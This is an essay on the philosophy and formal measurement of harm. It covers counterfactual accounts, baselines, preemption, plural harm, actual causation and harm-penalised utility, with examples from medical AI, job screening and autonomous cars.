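The philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks there is no single correct baseline. On this contextualist view, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and the conversation helps determine which alternative that is. Ben Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* discusses Norcross's main example, in which Norcross's father writes a will that leaves Norcross half of the estate. Without a will, Norcross would have inherited all of it, but Norcross has been a neglectful child who deserves none of it. People can truly say that the will harmed Norcross if they are discussing Norcross's plans to invest the whole estate, or that it was a benefit if they are discussing the neglect.

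Eggleston replies that this has very strange consequences for the word "harm". Someone could truly say that an act was not a harm but that they had correctly called it one yesterday. Nobody could truly say the same about whether the act took place in Colorado. Competent speakers also know that "I" and "here" refer to different things when different people say them, so they should have noticed if "harm" worked the same way.

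Eggleston prefers always to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent. In Norcross's counterexample, a scientist is about to inflict agony on a victim but first lets a visitor press one of a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. The visitor presses button 99, which prevents almost none of the pain, when button 0 would have prevented all of it. Norcross thinks the visitor harmed the victim, while Eggleston thinks the visitor behaved monstrously but benefited the victim slightly.

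Suppose a hospital with no screening service acts like the visitor and buys a tool that finds one tumour in a hundred, when another at the same price finds ninety. On Eggleston's baseline, the hospital has harmed none of the patients whose tumours the tool misses, unless a false all-clear made them worse off. Their families could still complain that the hospital failed in its duty, but they could not call that failure harm.

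Northcott avoids the trouble with conversations by putting the comparison into the claim itself. On this contrastive account, every claim about harm has the form "this event rather than that one caused this outcome rather than a better one". For example, the tool's missing the tumour rather than marking it caused the patient to live two years rather than ten. Once a speaker names both contrasts, the claim is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened. To choose the contrasts, Thieme proposes in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that each situation raises a question about what is good for the person, and that only some alternatives are relevant to that question.

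Carlson argues that neither context nor contrasts can rescue the CCA. Part of the difficulty, as Bradley points out, is that nobody could obey a rule against harming if every harm is relative to some alternative. This problem is serious for ethics but less so for measurement, because "eight years fewer than with a correct reading" is useful information even if no rule follows from it.

### The family and the hospital

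In Beckers and colleagues' brain tumour case, the family compares the death with what a doctor would have achieved, while the hospital accepts only comparisons with outcomes possible under its policy of using the AI.

An invented example shows what each side has right. Of 1,000 patients with operable tumours, doctors would find the tumour in 800 and the AI finds it in 900. The AI finds it in 160 patients whose tumours doctors would miss, and misses it in 60 whose tumours doctors would find. The family's relative was one of those 60.

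The patient may have been harmed even though the hospital has a good defence of its decision to use the AI. Nobody could have known in advance which patients would be among the 60, and going back to doctors would leave 100 more tumours undetected. But if we compare an outcome only with other outcomes of the same policy, the policy can never count as harming anyone, however bad it is. The guideline default failed for the allergic patient for the same reason.

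The family has shown that the patient was harmed, but not that the hospital chose badly. If the hospital had kept its doctors, the families of the other 160 patients could have made the same complaint about its failure to buy the AI.

The hospital may also be wrong that its policy was the best one. If a doctor and the AI each read every scan independently, they would find 960 of the tumours between them. That would take more of the doctors' time and probably produce more false alarms, but if the hospital could have managed both, using the AI alone was not the best policy.

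The baseline can also change over time. If an assessor measures harm against the standard of care, and hospitals later adopt the AI as that standard, the AI will be compared with itself. The 60 patients would then no longer be counted as harmed, even though just as many people would be dying of tumours that a doctor would have found. To compare harm between years, an assessor has to keep using the old baseline.

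### Whether a baseline can be justified

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default. They say that reasonable people can disagree about the choice, and they see it as an advantage that their definition makes such disagreement visible.

Their example of an autonomous car shows why this isn't enough. The car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. It steers into a safety fence, injuring the driver, Bob. The manufacturer assumed that drivers need ten seconds to take over, so it only let the system choose between steering into the fence and doing nothing. Doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the vehicle unhurt. If alerting the driver counts as an alternative, and Bob is right about his driving, the car left him much worse off than he could have been. The manufacturer should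 not have the final say on which alternatives count, because it chose the ones the system had.

An assessor can give reasons for preferring some baselines to others. Immerman's tests count against a simple before-and-after comparison, and against using past practice as the baseline if that practice was itself harmful. The choice also depends on the decision being made. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool should compare it with its current practice and with the other tools on sale. An engineer looking for a fault should compare the system with the same system working correctly. For a court deciding on compensation, what the defendant owed the patient matters most. Product law has its own baselines.

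What a patient was entitled to is the hardest baseline to justify, because no scan or trial can establish it. People can still support their views about it with reasons, such as what the hospital promised and what the law requires. Patients' expectations are a weaker guide than the restaurant example suggests. If every hospital in a country used a poor tool, patients would learn to expect poor readings, but they could still be entitled to better ones.

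Because some of this choice will always be open to dispute, an assessor should state the baseline before learning which verdict it leads to. If a second reasonable baseline would change the verdict, the assessor can report both results. For the patient in the table, the assessor would write that the patient lost eight years because of the error, compared with a correct mark on the scan, and lost no time because of the tool's use, compared with the same radiologist working alone.

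## Errors that another cause would have matched

Even when everyone agrees on the baseline, the CCA gives strange results when something else would have done the same damage anyway. In preemption, one cause produces an outcome that a second cause would otherwise have produced. In overdetermination, two or more causes operate together, and each would have been enough to produce the outcome.

In Norcross's story, the best-known preemption case in this debate, the basketball coach Bobby Knight takes offence at a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight would have dismembered Phil if he had not been applying what he learned in anger management.

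Suppose Phil's life would be worth 100 if Knight left him alone, 60 after the choking and 10 after the dismemberment. W1, the actual value, is 60. Without the choking, Knight would have dismembered Phil, so W0, the value in that case, is 10. Because W1 is higher than W0, on the CCA the choking did Phil no harm and benefited him by 50.

Beckers and colleagues describe a drone that has to find a rebel camp close to a refugee camp and bombs the refugees by mistake. The rebels were about to attack the refugees and would have killed them all. On the CCA, the bombing harmed none of the refugees.

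In a hypothetical case of overdetermination, an employer runs every job application through two AI screening tools from different vendors and rejects anyone whom either tool rejects. The first tool misreads a well-qualified applicant's degree, the second misreads her work history, and both reject her. Her life would be worth 80 with the job and is worth 50 without it.

- Without the first tool's error, the second tool would still have rejected her. W1 and W0 are both 50, so the first error did her no harm.
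- Without the second tool's error, the first tool would still have rejected her. The second error did her no harm either.
- Without both errors, she would have got the job, and her life would have been worth 80.

An incident database that used the CCA to score each error separately would therefore record both as harmless, even though the applicant lost a job because of them.

According to the abstract on LSE's site, Wingårdh thinks objections from special cases have limited force against counterfactual accounts. But these cases may be less unusual with AI, because organisations add second checks on purpose and two tools trained on similar data can easily make the same mistake.

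### Counting the errors together

Derek Parfit suggested that if X and Y each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, they harm the victim together, because the victim would have lived if both had acted differently. But this reasoning would also include a bystander, since the victim would have lived if X, Y and the bystander had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group of people for whom the victim would have lived if they had all acted differently. *A new principle of plural harm* (Jedenheim Edling, 2021) explains that Feit extended the idea from people to events of any kind. On this view, called plural harm, the two screening errors together harmed the applicant, although neither did so alone.

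Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, replies that the pair of errors makes no difference either. In one of Petersson's examples, a journal rejects a paper if either of two reviewers recommends rejection. Both do, and each would have said no even if the other had said yes. So if they had not both said no, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. Plural harm gives a different answer only because it is based on what would have happened if neither had said no. Petersson concludes that its supporters have to give up either plural harm or the idea behind the CCA, that harming someone means making a difference for the worse.

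Petersson rejects the idea of plural harm, but says that such acts can still be wrong and that the people who commit them can share responsibility for the result. This dispute is about the word "harm". Both sides can agree, and an investigator can report, that the applicant would have got the job if neither tool had made an error.

The plural harm account has more trouble with the Knight case. The dismemberment never happened, so it can't be grouped with the choking. Feit instead groups the choking with Knight's state of mind, perhaps his rage, because Phil would have been better off if neither had occurred. Johansson and Risberg answered that this fails however we fill in the story. If Knight would have left Phil alone without the rage, then the rage by itself is the smallest group whose absence would have left Phil better off, and the choking is not part of it. If other hostile feelings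 would have made Knight attack anyway, removing the rage and the choking would not have spared Phil.

Jedenheim Edling agrees that Feit's version fails but defends another. It replaces the search for the smallest group with the requirement that no event in the group would have left the victim better off if it had occurred without the others. Phil would still have been choked if the choking had occurred without the rage, and he would have been dismembered if the rage had occurred without the choking, so the two together harmed him.

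Both versions have a further rule for ties. Suppose three tools vote on an applicant, two votes are enough to reject her, and all three wrongly vote against her. Any two of the errors would have been enough, so three pairs tie as the smallest harmful group. Feit wants to say that all three errors together harmed her, so he also counts a collection of harmful groups as harmful.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, show that this rule leads to a contradiction. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Either pill alone would have cured him, but the two together also give him mild heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one pill, whichever it was, so each pill harmed him. By the rule, the two pills together harmed him. But with neither pill he would still have the headache, which is worse than the heartburn, so the two together also benefited him,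 and nothing can both harm and benefit the same person overall.

A supporter of plural harm could drop the rule but would still face another case from Carlson and colleagues. X shoots Z dead, and Y then fires at the body. Y would have killed Z if X had not. Every version of plural harm they discuss includes Y's shot in the group of acts that harmed Z, even though Z was already dead. Similarly, if the second screening tool ran hours after the first tool's rejection had gone out, its error would still belong to the harmful pair. An investigator needs to know which rejection took effect, and plural harm does not distinguish between them.

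### Comparing with doing nothing

In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman instead compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the person. If Knight had done nothing to Phil, Phil's life would have been worth 100 instead of 60, so the choking harmed him.

On this account, you also don't harm a sad friend by offering her kind words just because you would otherwise have taken her out for a meal.

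In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2025) object to Immerman's account on the grounds that people often do two things at once. In their example, Alexandra kicks Brianna fairly hard while singing her a very nice song, and Brianna's pleasure outweighs her pain. Alexandra would have sung even without the kick, and the kick plainly harmed Brianna. But if Alexandra had done nothing to her, Brianna would have missed the song and been worse off, so Immerman's account implies that the kick was harmless.

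AI systems also do several things at once. Suppose a hospital system gives a patient the wrong insulin dose and, at the same time, correctly warns the staff about an infection that would have killed the patient. The system would have given the warning whatever dose it gave. If the system had done nothing, the patient would have died, so on Immerman's account the wrong dose did no harm, no matter how ill it made the patient.

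One way to repair the account is to compare the agent doing only the act in question with the agent doing nothing. Johansson and Risberg answer with a case in which someone is injected with two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together but enormous pain separately. The repaired account implies that each injection harmed this person, because either one alone would have been painful, even though the person felt only pleasure.

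Immerman's account does not help with the two screening tools either, because if one tool had done nothing, the other would still have rejected the applicant. Carlson and colleagues list Immerman among the philosophers who think that a modified CCA needs plural harm as well.

### Thieme's question-centred account

Thieme holds that the only alternatives relevant to harm are those in which the person's life is close enough to the best one available to be worth wanting. A life meets this test if it is more like the best available life than the worst.

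In Thieme's version of the Knight case, Jill punches Jack, a rising film star, and ruins his face and his career. She could have left him alone, but if she hadn't punched him, she would have shot him dead.

1. List the possible outcomes. Jill leaves Jack alone, punches him or shoots him.
2. Sort them by the question. Thieme judges that Jack's life after the punch is more like his life if she shoots him, because both involve a brutal attack and a steep decline. Only being left alone passes.
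3. Compare the two groups. Jack would have been better off if Jill had neither punched nor shot him. Punching him is one way of doing one or the other, so the punch harmed him.

The method also works for overdetermination if a single agent produces both causes. In Thieme's example, Al Capone shoots a rival while setting off a bomb under him. The only outcome that passes is the one in which Capone does neither, so the shooting harmed the rival. An employer that runs two screening tools is in a similar position. The account doesn't yet cover two vendors acting separately, but Thieme expects it can be extended to them.

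Thieme admits that the sorting is vague. A more serious problem is that it can count small harms as benefits. In another of Thieme's examples, an investor could keep her holdings and lose nothing, but she buys shares in another company and loses a little. Two other purchases open to her would have ruined her. Her life is still much more like the best one available than the worst, so on this account the purchase benefits her. By the same reasoning, a light slap would benefit Jack if Jill could also have shot him, and a billing system that overcharged a customer by $5 would benefit the customer if it could also have emptied their bank account.

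Thieme's related complaint in *Actualism and Joint Harm* (2025) is that the leading accounts of harm hold fixed what the agent would otherwise have freely chosen to do. In Knight's case, they imply that he did no harm because he would otherwise have chosen to do something worse.

In *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, Thieme (2026) argues that no version of the counterfactual account can adequately handle these cases. That seems to include the question-centred account, which is a revision of the CCA. Thieme now thinks that a theory of harm also needs grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts that make it true, and defends a new account that includes it. For example, the fact that the employer turned the applicant down might be grounded in the fact that a particular tool rejected her.

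### Actual causation

Beckers and colleagues also look at how the outcome actually came about, but they use causal models. A causal model lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for each one that depends on others. To see what would happen if something changed, we set a variable to a new value and solve the equations again.

The but-for test involves changing the suspected cause and letting everything else follow. Under a definition of actual causation, something can count as a cause even if it fails that test. Beckers and colleagues use the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which involves changing the suspected cause while holding some other facts as they actually were.

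Let M be the model, e the external circumstances, X the suspected cause (one variable or several) and φ the outcome. The expression (M, e) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and those circumstances, and an arrow means that we set a variable by hand. X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of φ rather than φ′ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, e) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The suspected cause and the outcome both actually happened.
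- AC2: There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, such that (M, e) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] φ′, where φ′ rules out φ. If we change X to x′ and hold W at its actual values, we get the other outcome.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X would meet the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test.

Their worked example comes from Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a moment later a flaming cannonball hits his body. It would have killed him if he had still been alive. The model has five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

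- H: Batman has a heart attack.
- C: the cannonball hits him.
- S: he dies of the heart attack, so S = H.
- K: the cannonball kills him, so K = ¬S ∧ C. It can only kill him if the heart attack has not.
- D: he dies, so D = S ∨ K.

In the actual case, H and C are both 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. The but-for test sets H to 0. S then becomes 0 and K becomes 1, but D is still 1, so Batman dies anyway and the heart attack fails the test. If we set H to 0 but hold K at 0, because the cannonball did not in fact kill him, D is 0 and Batman lives. AC2 holds, and the heart attack caused his death.

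The cannonball did not cause Batman's death. If we set C to 0, he still dies of the heart attack, and we can't hold S at 0 because its actual value was 1. The definition therefore separates the real cause from the one that came too late, which plural harm failed to do for the shot at the dead body.

Almost everyone thinks such cases refute the simple but-for theory of causation. But Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, argues that scientific practice gives us good reason to keep a simple version of the theory, and that intuition goes firmly against it in only some of these cases.

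We can also apply the definition to the screening tools. Let A and B be 1 if the first and second tools reject the applicant, and let R = A ∨ B be the employer's rejection. If both tools run at once and both reject the applicant, changing only A or only B to 0 leaves R at 1, but changing both makes R = 0. The two errors together are therefore the cause, and each is only part of it. This is close to Feit's verdict, but it also deals with Petersson's objection that "not both" differs from "neither", because we have to specify which values A and B would have had in order to apply the definition.

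Suppose instead that the second tool only reads applications that the first has passed, and would have wrongly rejected this one. Then B = ¬A, and B is 0 because the first tool rejects the applicant. If we hold B at 0 and change A to 0, R becomes 0, so the first tool's error caused the rejection by itself. The first tool's vendor now looks worse than in the previous case, although its tool made the same mistake and the applicant lost the same job. Some philosophers would avoid this difference by counting each of two simultaneous causes as a cause in its own right. Courts have their own rules for causes that were each sufficient.

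### Harm and strict harm

To get from causation to harm, Beckers and colleagues add an outcome variable O, a utility u for each outcome, and the default utility d. We can now write their two conditions for harm in symbols. X = x harms someone if, for some alternative x′:

- H1: u(O = o) < d. The actual outcome o is worse than the default.
- H2: X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than some outcome o′, and u(O = o) < u(O = o′). The event caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

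It strictly harms them if a third condition holds as well:

- H3: u(O = o) ≤ u(O = o″), where o″ is what would have happened if X had been x′ and nothing had been held fixed. The alternative would not have made things worse.

If the default is that Batman is alive, his heart attack meets all three conditions. It meets H3 because he would have died even without it.

The two kinds of harm differ in the case of Bob's autonomous car, which steered into a safety fence because it was about to hit a stationary vehicle. Let O be 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if the fence injures him and 0 if the collision injures him more severely. The values of O are also the utilities, and the default utility is 1. F is 1 if the car steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing. FH is 1 if the car hits the fence, which happens if it steers there, so FH = F. CH is 1 if the car hits the vehicle, which happens if it does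 not hit the fence, so CH = ¬FH.

The actual values are F = 1, FH = 1, CH = 0 and O = 0.5. H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. To test H2, we change F to 0 but hold CH at 0, since the car did not hit the vehicle. Bob is then unhurt and O is 1. Steering into the fence therefore caused his injury rather than no injury, so H2 also holds and the car harmed him.

Testing H3 means changing F to 0 and holding nothing fixed. The car then hits the vehicle and O is 0, which is worse than the actual 0.5. H3 therefore fails, so the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that the car was justified in causing it.

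Bob complains that the car should have alerted him, so we let F take a third value, 2, for "alert the driver". If Bob is right about his driving, O would have been 1 had the car alerted him.

| What the car could have done instead | O if only F changes | H3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Fails | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Alert Bob | 1 | Holds | Strict harm |

Knight's case works like the second row. Leaving Phil alone was one of Knight's options, and the definition allows a comparison with any option in the model, not just what he would have done next. If the default is that Phil is unhurt, the choking strictly harmed him.

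### What the modeller decides

Under the definition, an error can harm someone even if a second cause would have done the same damage. A vendor whose tool wrongly rejects an applicant can't show that the error was harmless just by pointing to another tool that would have rejected her next. Measuring how much harm the error did requires a separate, quantitative definition.

Whoever draws the model still has a lot of influence over the verdict. If we leave out S and K in the Batman case and write only D = H ∨ C, the heart attack and the cannonball look like simultaneous causes, and the heart attack is only part of a cause. Beckers and colleagues do not expect every case to have a single correct model.

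Whether an act counts as harm also depends on which options the model includes and which outcome it treats as the default. In an example from Shiffrin, Veronica saves Betty from drowning in a river but breaks her arm. If the model's only options are the rescue that happened and no rescue, Veronica did not harm Betty. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, the verdict depends on the default. Veronica harmed Betty if the default is being alive and uninjured, but not if it is drowning. Beckers and colleagues find the second default quite defensible, since someone in a fast river may care only about getting out alive.

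Evidence can settle some of these choices. For the two screening tools, the employer's logs should record whether the second tool had already run when the first tool's rejection took effect, which determines which equations belong in the model. Engineers can test whether drivers who get eight seconds' warning can avoid a stationary vehicle, but neither the logs nor these tests settle which default to use.

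## Calculating the amount of harm

A yes-or-no test of harm does little to help a hospital choose between two AI tools, because each will probably harm somebody. The hospital needs to know how much harm each would do and how that compares with the benefits. Richens and colleagues have proposed one formula and Beckers and colleagues another, and the two can give different figures for the same patients.

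### A formula for harm and benefit

Richens and colleagues turn the CCA into a formula. If we already know the outcome of an action, its harm compared with a default action is

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Yā = y* | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum covers every outcome y* that the default action could have produced. The symbols mean:

- a is the action that the agent took, and ā is the default action.
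- x is the context, meaning facts that the action could not affect, such as the patient's medical history.
- y is the actual outcome, and y* is a possible outcome of the default action.
- Yā is the outcome that the same person would have had under the default action.
- U is utility, a number for how good an action and its outcome are for that person in that context.
- M is the causal model, which includes probabilities for the factors that nobody observed.
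- P(…) is the probability, given what actually happened, that the default action would have led to y*.
- max{0, …} is the person's loss if the default would have been better for them, and zero if it would not.

Suppose an AI tool fails to mark a tumour and the patient lives two more years. The default is a correct mark. According to the model, a correct mark would have given this patient a 60% chance of ten years, a 30% chance of two years and a 10% chance of dying in surgery. The harm is 0.6 × (10 − 2) = 4.8 years. The chance of dying in surgery counts towards the benefit, b, rather than reducing the harm. The formula for b is the same with the two utilities swapped, so b = 0.1 × (2 − 0) = 0.2 years.

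No patient loses exactly 4.8 years. This one lost either eight years or none, and the figure averages over what the model leaves uncertain.

To judge an action before taking it, we average h and b over the outcomes it might have. Richens and colleagues prove that

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

where E stands for an average, or expected value. The gain in expected utility from choosing a over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. The proof is short. For any pair of actual and counterfactual outcomes, the difference in utility is either a gain, which counts in b, or a loss, which counts in h. In the tumour example, the patient got two years instead of an expected 6.6, and 0.2 − 4.8 = −4.6.

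*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) adapts the idea to AI advice, which can cause harm only if the expert would have been right without it.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate their formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

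To calculate harm, we also need to know which patients each treatment saves. In the model, half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. These traits are independent, so 100 patients divide as follows.

| Patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Live | Live | Live |
| 10 | Live | Live | Die |
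| 24 | Die | Live | Live |
| 6 | Die | Live | Die |
| 16 | Die | Die | Live |
| 4 | Die | Die | Die |

If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies on it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms the 10 patients in the second row but benefits 40 others, while Treatment 1 benefits 30. Each treatment has a net gain of 30 lives, as the theorem requires.

The figure of 10 depends on allergy being independent of whether a patient would survive untreated. If only patients who would have died untreated were allergic, Treatment 2 would harm nobody, and if only robust patients were allergic, it would harm 20. The survival rate under Treatment 2 would be 80% in every case.

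Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast this kind of harm with interventionist harm. A treatment does interventionist harm if patients with the same known characteristics would have done better on average with the alternative. By that definition, neither treatment is harmful and there is no reason to prefer either. They argue that this definition is closer to medical practice, because a doctor can meet the standard of care with either of two treatments that did equally well in trials, even if each kills some patients whom the other would have saved.

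### Giving harm extra weight

Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. Someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer it, because they would accept one more unit of harm in exchange for one more unit of benefit. In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) interpret "do no harm" to mean that this exchange is a bad one, because killing a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved a life.

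To build this into a decision, Richens and colleagues replace utility with a harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y; M) = U(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y; M)

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent requires 1 + λ units of benefit to offset each unit of harm, so at λ = 1 it requires two. At λ = 0 it maximises ordinary utility.

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours Treatment 1. But suppose a better version of Treatment 2 saves 82% of patients and harms 9%. At λ = 1 it scores 0.82 − 0.09 = 0.73, so Treatment 1 still scores higher, even though two more patients in every hundred die under it. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that more people will usually die when policymakers maximise a utility that penalises counterfactual harm.

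Someone who would rather die of a disease than of its treatment could reasonably accept those odds for themselves. Accepting them as a policy for a whole health service is harder to defend. Nobody knows in advance which patients are allergic, so every patient has a better chance of surviving with the improved Treatment 2.

Avoiding harm can require giving up much less benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the default was no drug. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. Compared with the dose with the best average effect, a dose with 2% less average effect had 90% less expected harm, and one with 0.2% less had half the expected harm.

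These percentages don't show how little harm there was to begin with. With the paper's parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is roughly 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10 points. Utility covers only symptoms, so side effects do not count. The illustration shows that harm and average effect can change at very different rates, but a doctor could not use it to choose a dose.

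*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies a similar penalty to AI systems that learn to make a series of decisions. In its invented example, four patients each have two rounds of treatment. Operating on everyone in both rounds gives the highest total outcome, 30, but medication would have been better in half of the cases. Operating only in the first round lowers the total to 29 and that share to a quarter.

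### The investment assistant

A penalty for harm is different from ordinary caution about risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80, and her return averages $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

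- An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.
- An assistant that also penalises variance never makes the clever trade. With a small penalty it enlarges the investment, and with a bigger one it cancels it.
- An assistant that penalises harm makes the clever trade if λ is above about 12. Otherwise it multiplies the investment by 20.

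The variance penalty fails because it covers all of Alice's uncertainty, including market swings she would have faced without an assistant. The harm penalty covers only losses that the assistant's action adds, but λ has to be very high for it to protect her. An assistant with λ = 10 would still multiply her investment by 20, even though it would require eleven dollars of benefit for every dollar of harm.

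### Objectives based only on outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove that giving bad outcomes a lower score, without using counterfactuals, cannot prevent needless harm in every environment. This holds even with extra deductions for deaths after a dangerous treatment. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the action, the context and the actual outcome. An action is needlessly harmful (their term is "strictly harmful") if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For any factual objective, there is some change of environment after which pursuing it can lead to needlessly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains in the new environment. Maximising harm-penalised utility with a positive λ never leads to needlessly harmful actions.

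An invented example shows why. Suppose Treatment 3 also saves 80% of patients and harms 10% in every city. In City A, everyone allergic to Treatment 2 would have died untreated, so Treatment 2 harms nobody. In City B, everyone allergic to it would have survived untreated, so it harms 20%. Every treatment has the same survival rate in both cities, so a factual objective must rank Treatments 2 and 3 the same way in both. If it ranks Treatment 2 higher, it leads to needless harm in City B. If it ranks Treatment 3 higher, it leads to needless harm in City A. If it ranks them equally, it allows the more harmful choice in both.

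The theorem makes several assumptions:

- For the default and at least two other actions, the best outcome of any one is better for the person than the worst outcome of any other. This would fail for a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated.
- No hidden factor influences both the agent's choice of action and the outcome.
- The objective stays the same when the environment changes.
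- Harm means counterfactual harm compared with a stated default.

The theorem shows that a bad environment exists, not that an AI system is likely to encounter one. Richens and colleagues give a more concrete case. If untreated patients' symptoms varied widely and aripiprazole made those symptoms less variable, an agent that penalised variance would choose a dose with less benefit and more harm than the dose with the best average outcome.

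The last assumption matters most. Anyone who cares only about interventionist harm will see nothing wrong in either city, because the same number of people survive with either treatment. A harm-averse agent does better only if it has the right causal model. Trials that compared survival rates would give the same results in both cities, so the agent would have to learn who was allergic in some other way.

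### Whether harm aversion is consistent

Penalising harm can also produce strange rankings. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* describes three options for treating tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
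| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever a new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment. If utility equals rank, all three options have an average utility of 3.5, so none does interventionist harm.

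The circle depends on counting people without measuring how much each gains or loses, and on changing the baseline at every step. If the hospital kept "no treatment" as the baseline throughout, strong antibiotics would harm between a third and a half of patients, and weak ones between two-thirds and five-sixths. Each option would then have its own harm rate, and the rates could not form a circle.

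*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) answers another charge of incoherence, from Gelman and Mikhaeil. Their example is a game of Russian roulette in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. A utility function that gives only half credit for the lives the safer gun saves can recommend the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

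Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release people before trial or impose cash bail. About 86% avoid rearrest with bail and 83% without it. If each person's outcome with bail is independent of their outcome without it, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people but causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be especially careful not to cause harm might reasonably choose release.

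Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, provided that the axioms apply to everything that could have happened to a person and not just to what did. This answers the charge of incoherence but not Sarvet and Stensrud's objection, because a consistent preference can still lead to more deaths.

### Different figures for the same treatments

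Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action, and actual causation instead of the but-for test. If an event caused outcome o rather than a better outcome o′, its harm relative to that alternative is

QH = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here u is the utility of an outcome and d is the default utility. For each qualifying alternative outcome, the loss is either d or the alternative's utility, whichever is lower, minus the utility of the actual outcome. The harm is the largest of these losses, or zero if the event did not cause the outcome.

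For example, suppose a waiter can expect a $20 tip, but the diner has only $5 and leaves $1. If we measure utility in dollars, the diner has done $4 of harm, because $5 was the most the waiter could have received. A diner with $30 who left $1 would have done $19 of harm.

The expanded 2026 version of the paper applies this definition to Treatments 1 and 2. It sets the default utility to that of being cured, so each death that a treatment causes counts as one unit of harm. The figures are derived from the table of 100 patients.

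The 20 patients in the last two rows die under Treatment 1. Treatment 2 would have saved 16 of them, so giving them Treatment 1 instead causes their deaths. The other 4 would have died whatever anyone did, so Treatment 1 does not harm them, and its total harm is 16.

Twenty patients also die under Treatment 2, which kills each of them before the disease can. Under the definition of actual causation, we can hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill them. If we do, they would have lived without the treatment, so Treatment 2 harms all 20, including the 4 who would have died whatever was done.

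We can separate the assumptions behind the gap by changing one at a time.

| Method of counting | Harmed by Treatment 1 | Harmed by Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, compared only with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0 | 10 |
| But-for test, compared with every alternative | 16 | 16 |
| Actual causation, compared with every alternative (Beckers and colleagues) | 16 | 20 |

Comparing with every alternative adds 16 patients to the number harmed by Treatment 1 and 6 to the number harmed by Treatment 2. The broader notion of cause adds the other 4. The amount of harm also depends on the choice of default. If the default is "no treatment", leaving every patient untreated harms none of them, but by the method of Beckers and colleagues it would harm 46 of the 100.

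Treatment 1 is less harmful under both definitions. Richens and colleagues' definition gives this result because of 10 patients who would have recovered without treatment, while Beckers and colleagues' definition gives it because of 4 patients who would have died whatever anyone did, which seems a much weaker reason to prefer Treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues reply that Treatment 1 leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would. Medicine usually measures a drug's harm against a placebo, so a doctor would call Treatment 1 less effective for those 16 patients, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues instead compare each patient's outcome with the best that any option would have achieved for that patient. Oddly, the measured harm of an existing AI tool could then rise when a rival company released a better one, even though the existing tool's patients were doing no worse than before.

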